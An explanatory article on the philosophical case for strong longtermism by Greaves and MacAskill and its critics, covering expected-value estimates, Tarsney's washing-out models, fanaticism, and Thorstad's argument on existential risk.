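# Philosophical criticisms of Hilary Greaves's strong longtermism and the replies

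## The argument for strong longtermism and its versions, 2019 to 2025

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism makes the bolder claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do now. Its best-known defence is "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. It appeared as a working paper in September 2019, a substantial rewrite in June 2021 and a book chapter in 2025. The thesis changed between the first two versions, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

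The basic argument for strong longtermism starts from the premises that a vast number of people may live after us and that their well-being matters as much as ours. Some things we can do now, such as lowering the risk of human extinction, would slightly improve their prospects. Across so many people, a slight improvement can do more good than anything we can do for people alive today. Developing the argument mostly involves specifying the number of future people, the size of the improvement and the comparison with present benefits precisely enough to check.

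### The ideas behind the argument

Greaves and MacAskill make all their claims *ex ante*, which means they judge an option by the information available at the time of the decision, whatever happens afterwards. Buying a smoke alarm, for example, can be a good decision ex ante even if the house never catches fire. They do not claim that anyone knows how the far future will turn out.

The usual measure of ex ante value is expected value, the average of an option's possible values weighted by their probabilities. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a plainer companion piece, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. By the same calculation, a 1% chance that a trillion people will live gives an expected ten billion future people.

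Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so the loss from human extinction would include the well-being of everyone who would otherwise have lived. Greaves and MacAskill use this view to measure value in their initial calculations, and argue separately that their conclusion holds without it.

Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to the 2021 text, distinguishes an axiological version of strong longtermism, about the value of our actions, from a deontic one, about what we should do. An action can have the best effects without being a duty. If a child asks you to wade into a pond for her football, her joy might outweigh the damage to your clothes, and yet you may have no duty to wade in.

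### The 2019 working paper

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill made an axiological and a deontic claim about "a wide class of decision situations". The axiological claim is that the option that is best ex ante is one of a fairly small set of options whose ex ante effects on the very long-run future are best. The deontic claim is the same, but about the option one ought to choose. They took the very long run to start a surprisingly long time from now, say 100 or even 1000 years. They concluded that in practice we can often begin by ignoring everything that happens before then, and that short-run effects are little more than tie-breakers.

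The 2019 paper's test case is a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it on whatever project would most improve the world. Most of the paper defends the claim for her alone, and a later part extends it to other choices.

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁵. This figure follows, for example, from a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which makes 10¹⁷ people, and 1% of that is 10¹⁵.

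They then compared two actions with a formula. Let *t* be the length of the short run and *T* the length of the whole period under consideration. Let Δ*S* be the average difference the choice makes to expected value at a moment in the short run, and Δ*L* the average difference in the long run. The total difference is *t*·Δ*S* + (*T* − *t*)·Δ*L*. Because the long run is so much longer, even a tiny Δ*L* can determine which action is better. On the figures above, humanity has an expected 100,000 centuries ahead of it, so a long-run benefit outweighs the best benefit available in the coming century if it is worth more than one hundred-thousandth as much per century. Greaves and MacAskill called that "a very low bar". They offered this only as a plausibility argument, because it leaves open whether anyone can produce such a benefit.

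The argument also requires giving future well-being full weight. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for valuing a good thing less merely because it comes later. With a discount of 1% a year and a constant population, the far future no longer dominates, because everything after the first hundred years makes up only about 37% of total value. In the 2019 paper, value after the first century is given as about one third of the value within it. The correct ratio is nearer 58%, and one third is roughly the later period's share of the total.

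The case for a zero rate starts from a distinction between money and well-being. A pound in ten years is worth less than a pound now because we expect to be richer by then, and an extra pound matters less to richer people. Joy and suffering do not lose value in this way. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years, with no other consequences. It seems clear that one should save the two.

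Opinion on the rate of pure time preference is less uniform than the 2019 paper suggested. In that paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that they knew of no moral philosophers who would defend a positive rate. In 2021 they described a nearly universal consensus against one among philosophers but acknowledged exceptions, including views that let us give more weight to our own contemporaries. In a survey they cite, 38% of economists with expertise on discounting endorsed a rate of zero or very close to it. They concede that the argument fails for anyone who accepts even a modest positive rate.

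### The 2021 revision

When the Global Priorities Institute (2021), the Oxford research centre that issued both working papers, announced the new version, the first change on its list was a revised definition. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, no longer spoke of a wide class of decisions. Axiological strong longtermism now concerned "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it had two clauses:

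- Every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
- Every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

"Near-best" means close to the maximum available benefit, measured as a proportion of the distance from zero to that maximum. Zero is the status quo, which Greaves and MacAskill take to be wasting the money or time in question. The far future begins about 100 years from the decision. These definitions do not imply that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms, and the remark about tie-breakers no longer appears.

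The deontic thesis now has clauses that match those of the axiological thesis. In these same situations, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill derive the deontic thesis from the axiological one using a premise about duty when the stakes are very high.

The revision also changed the main example to a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes. Shivani now comes second, along with Adam, a graduate choosing between training as a development economist and training as an AI safety researcher. Greaves and MacAskill say these are the most important decisions people face, precisely because we can expect to influence the far future through them. They now call it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects also dominate in many other choices, such as whether to have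 a child.

Both clauses rest on an intermediate claim, the benefit ratio, that the highest far-future benefits attainable without net harm to the near future are many times greater than the highest attainable near-future benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that no option does more than 1 unit of near-future good, while some option does 1000 units of far-future good and no near-future harm. Any option within 10% of the best overall must then score at least 900. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 899 must come from the far future, as the second clause requires.

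The first clause needs a restriction. Adding an option that benefits the far future by 5000 units but harms the near future by 4500 would raise the standard for what is near-best for the far future, even though the option's net value is only 500. The 1000-unit option would no longer meet that standard. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove the first clause only for a set of choices that excludes every option doing net near-term harm. They regard the restriction as innocuous for their purposes.

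### The numbers of 2021

Establishing the benefit ratio requires an upper bound on near-future benefits and a lower bound on the best far-future ones. Greaves and MacAskill based the upper bound on insecticide-treated bednets against malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time that bednets saved a life for about $4000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill allowed that something more speculative might do better, and they set aside work to prevent farm animal suffering.

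The argument now used three estimates of the size of the future. The main one was 10²⁴ expected future beings, a billion times the 2019 figure. It drew on scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, to 10⁴⁵, if conscious digital beings fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate any average of this kind, since a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy alone contributes 10³² expected people.

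Greaves and MacAskill recognized that readers might distrust a case that depends on such scenarios, so they added a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assigns zero probability to space settlement and digital minds.

Each far-future figure is the expected future population multiplied by the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that $100 buys. One example is the search for the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across, which would cost at most $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of such an impact in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. They assumed a 1% chance that an impact would cause extinction, and that seeing the asteroid coming would cut that risk by 5%. The search would therefore reduce extinction risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, which saves 300,000 lives in expectation on the main population estimate.

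For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill used a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the century, the average of the two lower results from a 2017 study that used three methods. They assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. For AI, the catastrophe they considered was a superintelligent system, or a ruler who controls one, taking permanent power. They put its chance at 0.1% over the century and supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such cases.

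| Use of $100 (inputs of 2021) | Lives saved if 10²⁴ to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-future benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard, NASA's past asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

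Every far-future option beats bednets on the first two estimates. On the restricted estimate, the Spaceguard Survey still does, but that money has already been spent. Of the options still open in 2021, only AI safety beats bednets on this estimate, by a factor of 4000. Pandemic preparedness falls just short, and the asteroid search falls short by a factor of about 800. For a reader who does not count on space settlement or digital minds, the case therefore depends entirely on AI safety.

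The AI safety example also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much a given sum spent on AI safety achieves. Their 0.1% chance of catastrophe is a cautious reading of expert opinion, which they say tends to range from 1% to 10%; a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers had a median of 5%. The share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent is their own estimate. It also assumes that the field is neglected, and they were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

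If 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation as the same sum spent on bednets if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which could be 4,000 times too high before bednets did better. Bednets would do better if, for example, the risk of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination of beliefs unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious.

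Estimates for asteroid defence depend heavily on the inputs. In their companion piece of the same year, Greaves and colleagues also assumed 10¹⁴ people to come, but took their asteroid numbers from a 2007 estimate, in which a $20 billion deflection system halves a one-in-a-million risk. On those numbers, deflection costs $400 per life, ten times better than bednets. The 2021 working paper's figure for the asteroid search, on the same population, is more than eight thousand times less favourable. The two projects differ, but most of the gap comes from the assumptions about risk. The finding that only AI beats bednets on the restricted estimate is therefore fragile, and using the 2007 numbers would strengthen the case for longtermism.

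### Cluelessness, and the weak points the authors name

Compared with the 2019 paper, the 2021 version adds a full section on cluelessness, the worry that we cannot tell, even in expectation, whether our actions make the far future better or worse. It also adds a full section on fanaticism, the worry about letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any sure but modest benefit.

The simplest form of cluelessness arises because even a shopping trip can change which people exist centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects are equally unpredictable for every option, so they cancel out in expectation. They think funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also discuss unawareness, the fact that some relevant possibilities have not occurred to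 us, and argue that it does not require a deep change of method.

A harder version of the objection is that, with so little evidence, a rational person should have a range of probabilities for each outcome rather than one exact probability. If bednets come out better on some probabilities in the range, strong longtermism is no longer determinately true. The authors reply that no reasonable range would include a probability as low as the one in their 0.001-lives example, but they grant that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should hold that probability as their single best estimate. The concession matters because many critics will think this evidence supports a range.

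The last form concerns ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Someone with that preference might favour bednets, because trials have measured their effects fairly well. Greaves and MacAskill think the preference irrational. They add that an altruist with it should worry about ambiguity in how the world will go, rather than in the size of their own contribution. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and paying for pandemic preparedness does not obviously make it more ambiguous.

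At the end of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill list what they think are the weakest points in the axiological case: the cost-effectiveness numbers for particular attempts to benefit the far future, the right treatment of cluelessness, and whether expected value is too "fanatical" a guide here. They don't list population ethics or the deontic thesis, both of which have since drawn sustained criticism.

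### The 2025 chapter

The third version appeared as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), an open-access volume from Oxford University Press. The volume includes both supporters and critics of longtermism, and one of its editors, David Thorstad, is among the critics. The chapter keeps the paper's title and repeats the 2021 version's wording in its discussion of unawareness.

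In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney take up the question of scope that the 2021 revision had left open. They point to a gap between the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive one, but reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

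## Fading effects and tiny probabilities, from 2019

The argument for strong longtermism only works if the improvements we make to humanity's prospects last. If the expected difference between two options, such as bednets and asteroid detection, shrank quickly with each century, the near future would determine which is better, however many people came afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill call the claim that effects fade this way the washing-out hypothesis, and consider it a natural reason to doubt their view.

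The hypothesis concerns differences that we can foresee, since unpredictable ones cancel out in expectation. There is some evidence that our foresight gets worse over longer periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney notes that social and technological forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and says he knows of no collection of forecasts that extend more than a century. It is also hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects their own actions would have centuries later.

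### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in some decisions, but reply that they need not fade when a choice influences which persistent state the world ends up in. A persistent state, which they called an "attractor state" in 2019, is a condition that we can expect to last extremely long once the world has entered it. If the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, shifting the odds between them has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

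Extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state, since the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. They argue that survival is persistent too, because humanity's expected future is so long. They also apply the idea to a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, which would not age and could copy itself indefinitely.

Both states have to persist, and survival is less likely to do so. If an asteroid survey saves humanity this century and a war destroys it in the next, the survey has extended humanity's existence by about a hundred years. The 2021 population estimates average over such possibilities to give a single number. Tarsney's paper makes the dependence on later risks explicit.

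### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney assumes that we should maximise expected total well-being and can give every outcome an exact probability, which leaves fading as the only issue. On most empirical questions he picks values unfavourable to longtermism, to test whether it still holds.

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and produces 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. The other pays for work on existential risk, such as research on pandemics, and he counts its benefits only from a thousand years after the grant. If 10,000 QALYs make one unit of value, the second grant is better when its expected value exceeds 1.

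The second grant raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now by a small amount, *p*. To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that humanity could improve its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. The grant buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, or two trillionths of them, so its proportional share of one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this estimate far too low, since the first dollars spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average dollar.

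Later events can cancel the grant's effect. A war might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved, or a new intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and writes *r* for the number expected per year. If *r* is constant, the probability that none has happened by time *t* is e⁻ʳᵗ, so *r* works like a discount rate.

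In the steady-state model, humanity never settles other stars, and civilisation produces the same value *v*ₑ every year until a final date *T*. The grant's expected value is

EV = *p* · *v*ₑ · ∫₀ᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ d*t*

In the cubic growth model, humanity spreads through space at a constant speed *s*. The number of stars within reach, *n*(*st*), grows roughly with the cube of time, and each settled star adds value *v*ₛ per year:

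EV = *p* · ∫₀ᵀ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ · *n*(*st*)] · e⁻ʳᵗ d*t*

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| *p*, increase in the chance of survival to year 1000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *v*ₑ, yearly value on Earth | 600,000 units (6 billion QALYs) |
| *v*ₛ, yearly value per settled star | 30,000 units (300 million people) |
| *s*, speed of settlement, starting in year 1000 | one tenth of the speed of light |
| Stars per cubic light year, within 130,000 light years | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
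| Stars per cubic light year, beyond that | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *T*, steady state | 500 million years |
| *T*, cubic growth | 10¹⁴ years |

The steady-state threshold comes almost directly from multiplying *p* by *v*ₑ, which gives 0.000000012 units a year, or about one hour of healthy life for each year that the effect lasts. To match 10,000 QALYs, the effect must last about 83 million years on average. The existential-risk grant is therefore better only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

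With space settlement, the threshold is 0.000135 a year, more than ten thousand times higher, so an effect that lasts about 7,400 years on average is enough.

| *r* per year | Value of the grant, steady state | Value of the grant, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
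| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

As long as most of the value comes from settlement spreading within the Milky Way, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the grant ten thousand times as valuable. The effect lasts ten times as long, and in that time settlers reach a thousand times as many stars.

Tarsney thinks the threshold of 0.000135 lies towards the high end of plausible long-run rates, which favours longtermism, but he does not consider this obvious. Published estimates of current existential risk generally imply a rate of at least 0.0001 a year. The most pessimistic, a 50% chance of extinction within a century, implies about 0.007. If the rate stayed that high indefinitely, the public health grant would be the better option in both models.

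The steady-state result is also very sensitive to *p*. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 100 million for $1 million. That is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure, and using it in the steady-state formula raises the threshold to about 0.006 a year. If we trust that estimate, a future confined to Earth can be enough for longtermism.

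In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we are clueless about which present actions would have good effects a billion years from now, and that the expected impact would be negligible even if we could guess. This is a problem for the largest population scenarios of 2021, which run for trillions of years. The cubic growth model does not depend on such remote benefits. With *r* at 0.00001, the grant beats public health by a factor of 33,200, and 99% of its value arrives within about a million years.

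Tarsney leaves open another way for effects to fade. Civilisation might survive for a very long time but drift between good and bad conditions, so that its existence would be worth little on average. He doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly, but thinks it deserves investigation.

### Uncertainty about the rate

So far the calculation has used one value of *r* at a time. Nobody knows the true value, and averaging over the possibilities greatly changes the result. Suppose someone is sure that humanity will settle the stars if it survives, and is 99.9% confident that *r* is 0.001 and 0.1% confident that it is 0.000001. The existential-risk grant is nearly worthless if *r* is 0.001, but its average value is still about 47,000 units, almost all of it from the 0.1% chance that *r* is 0.000001.

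A civilisation also gains evidence that nullifying events are rare the longer it goes without one. Someone who is unsure of the rate of such events should therefore discount the distant future at close to the lowest rate they consider possible.

Tarsney extends this reasoning to the other inputs by setting minimum probabilities that a reasonable person should assign. He sets at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement and, if settlement happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is 0.000001 or less. With the remaining probability assigned to the steady-state model and an *r* of 0.001, the existential-risk grant is worth 47 units. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives as computer simulations, and a 1 in 100 chance of settlement at 80% of the speed of light. These additions raise the grant's value to more than 100 billion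 units.

An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probabilities of the last two possibilities might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident because neither requires technology known to be impossible, but he concedes that such judgements are partly subjective.

Expected value thus favours longtermism, but this result rests uncomfortably on tiny probabilities. On the cautious inputs, the grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference to survival. Most of the value also depends on assumptions that may have a one-in-a-million chance of being true, which brings the combined probability to 2 × 10⁻²⁰. On more optimistic inputs, Tarsney thinks the combined probability could be 10⁻⁸ or higher. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that for others it may depend on optimistic empirical claims.

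### Fanaticism and the cost of avoiding it

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the same problem with a starker example. One option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸) lives and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save nobody and let a thousand people die.

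Many people think it must at least be permissible to save the thousand, and so reject fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that anyone can reject it without unacceptable consequences.

Their main reason comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020). In its central example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, for a hundred years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and will almost certainly die that night.

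Each trade seems to be an improvement, but the whole series seems foolish. One can accept that the final ticket is the best, which is fanaticism. One can hold that some trade was a mistake, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or one can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket may be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

Timidity means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads to extreme risk aversion in other cases, even though timidity may sound like common sense. It can also make a choice depend on things that the choice cannot affect. For example, a timid theory might put a ceiling on how valuable the world can be. An extra life then adds less value the closer the world already is to the ceiling, so the right decision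 on Earth may depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy.

Hayden Wilkinson develops this last problem in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of history contains, adding a long shot can raise the chance of reaching each level of total value more than adding a modest sure benefit would. Someone who accepts the principle must then prefer the long shot.

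Suppose the uncertainty is about lives in an ancient civilisation, which nobody can now change. An opponent of fanaticism might say that the right choice between the sure benefit and the long shot depends on what archaeologists would find there, which seems absurd. Or the opponent might say that the sure benefit would be better whatever archaeologists found. But then the opponent must prefer the long shot before learning what is there, while knowing that any discovery would reverse that preference. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible.

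Jeffrey Sanford Russell disagrees in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, a 2021 working paper that *Noûs* published in 2024. He examines the arguments from unaffected events and from what one would prefer after learning more. Both rely on attractive general principles, but Russell shows that the full versions of those principles are inconsistent with fanaticism.

The St Petersburg game shows how this can happen. It pays 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value prefers playing to any prize the game can pay. Two independent copies of the game are equally good beforehand, but whatever the first turned out to pay, that person would then prefer the second. A person who maximises expected value therefore also has preferences that would change whatever they learned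 about the first game's outcome.

Restricted versions of the principles still support fanaticism, and Russell finds that every consistent view is strange. His result considerably weakens Wilkinson's case, because fanatics cannot claim that only their opponents face these difficulties. But the paradox of the tickets remains, since it does not depend on either principle.

### Ignoring small probabilities

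The most direct alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself. Buffon's threshold would exclude even the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of AI safety spending buys. Monton's would allow Tarsney's grant, with its probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, unless the grant's value also depends on one-in-a-million assumptions about the future.

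Thresholds also have a technical problem. A person's chance of dying in an accident may be 1 in 100, but the chance of dying at one particular minute on one particular road is tiny. Dividing the outcomes finely enough puts every possible accident below the threshold, so the whole risk is ignored.

Tarsney describes a method that avoids this, in which one orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts the same small share of probability from each end, and calculates the expected value of what remains. The result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. The size of the cut needed to reverse a decision also measures how far the decision depends on extreme possibilities. For the two grants, that cut might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic inputs and 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones.

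Tarsney's own proposal, developed in a 2020 working paper and in *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025), uses stochastic dominance to limit fanaticism. Given realistic uncertainty about the rest of the world, dominance requires us to choose the option with the higher expected value in most ordinary choices, but not when the difference between options comes from tiny enough probabilities. Tarsney regards existential risk reduction as a borderline case. He thinks that, on this view, we probably must still fund it when it has the higher expected value, but that other reasonable estimates would make it optional.

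Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 in 1,000, which is above Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability, but the probability that a particular donor prevents such a catastrophe is far smaller.

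### Society's chances and a donor's

Greaves and MacAskill also reply to the charge of fanaticism by arguing that the probabilities are not tiny for society as a whole. People sensibly wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of death is about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so it should not count as fanatical.

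The comparison shows that such probabilities can matter, but wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice from the driver. At $4000 per life, $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. Society would be giving up those lives for a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference. That is much less extreme than the one-in-a-trillion gamble, but seat belts offer little guidance about whether to make a real sacrifice like this. An opponent of fanaticism can also justify wearing a seat belt as a lifelong habit, since the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is roughly 1 in 100 in the United States.

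The figure of 1 in 100,000 also leaves out the probability that the future is as large as the calculation assumes. This may not matter for AI safety, which is more cost-effective than bednets even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people. Pandemic preparedness is more cost-effective than bednets only if the future is larger. Greaves and MacAskill note that a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would be enough for their low estimate of 10¹⁸. But spending $250 billion on pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 2.2 million. If the low estimate rests on that one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that the money secures the larger future is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, even when the whole of society pays.

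An individual's chances are smaller still. If $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk and the effect is proportional, a $10,000 gift buys a reduction of 1 in 10 billion. The 2021 paper gives the same result but starts from $10 billion, which would make it 1 in 100 billion; its estimate for AI safety, earlier in the paper, uses $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that we are unlikely to find everyday decisions that rely on such a small probability without seeming fanatical. Their closest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, and they admit that this may not be why people do it.

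They therefore allow that the probabilities may be too small for an individual to act on but not for society. This position is awkward because 100,000 gifts of $10,000 make up the $1 billion. If each donor may ignore a 1 in 10 billion chance, all of them together may pass up the 1 in 100,000 chance that society supposedly ought to take. If each donor should instead consider what the whole group can achieve, they can't decide on the individual probability alone, and they need some reason to think that enough others will give. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about very low probabilities, which psychologists have found unreliable. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat the argument.

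## Thorstad on existential risk and the scope of longtermism, from 2021

In Tarsney's models, preventing extinction achieves little if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point against people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the higher the risk, the harder the second claim is to defend. He accepts expected value and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, so the dispute is mainly about how long humanity can expect to last.

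### Why high risk does not make prevention more valuable

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that each carries the same extinction risk *r*, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the world is

*v* · [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the action is worth

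*fr* · *v*/*r* = *fv*

The action's value does not depend on *r*, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the action lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. It therefore has a 2% chance of preventing extinction, which would save an expected five centuries, so it is worth 0.1 centuries. If *r* is 2%, the same proportional cut has only a 0.2% chance of preventing extinction but would save an expected 50 centuries, so it is also worth 0.1 centuries.

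Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century. If we instead compare cuts of one percentage point, prevention is worth less when risk is high. The cut is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 2% and 0.05 centuries when it is 20%.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the action cuts risk by 10% in every future century, its value at 20% risk rises to only five-ninths of the value of the present century. Assuming that the value of each century grows with the square of time helps a great deal, but mostly if the risk is low. A 10% cut in risk this century is then worth 4.5 times the present century at 20% risk and 49,950 times at 0.2%.

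With ten billion people per century, a tenth of a century is still a billion lives. So Thorstad's result does not show that prevention is a poor use of money, since that also depends on its cost. He accepts that prevention may be quite valuable at current levels of spending.

### The time of perils hypothesis

The assessment changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

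Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let *q* be the risk per century afterwards. The action is now worth

*fv* · [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr* · (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ · *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds *fv*. The rest is the chance that the action makes the difference, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

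If the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the safe future is worth 999 centuries. The action has a 2% chance of saving humanity in the first century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second. Multiplying these three numbers gives the action a value of about 16 centuries, 160 times its value under constant risk. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the action is worth about 0.4 centuries.

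| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

*Value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.*

Someone who thinks the current risk is 20% therefore needs the danger to end soon and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none of them convincing.

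Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. A more united world would take better account of everyone's interests, but he thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change than this. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, the number of people its government cares about would grow only twentyfold.

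Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly worry about new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct them at Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to let others pay.

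The remaining argument is that settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on any one of them. Settlement would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic might well reach Mars too. Distance could protect settlements around other stars, but Thorstad expects that establishing them would take many millennia.

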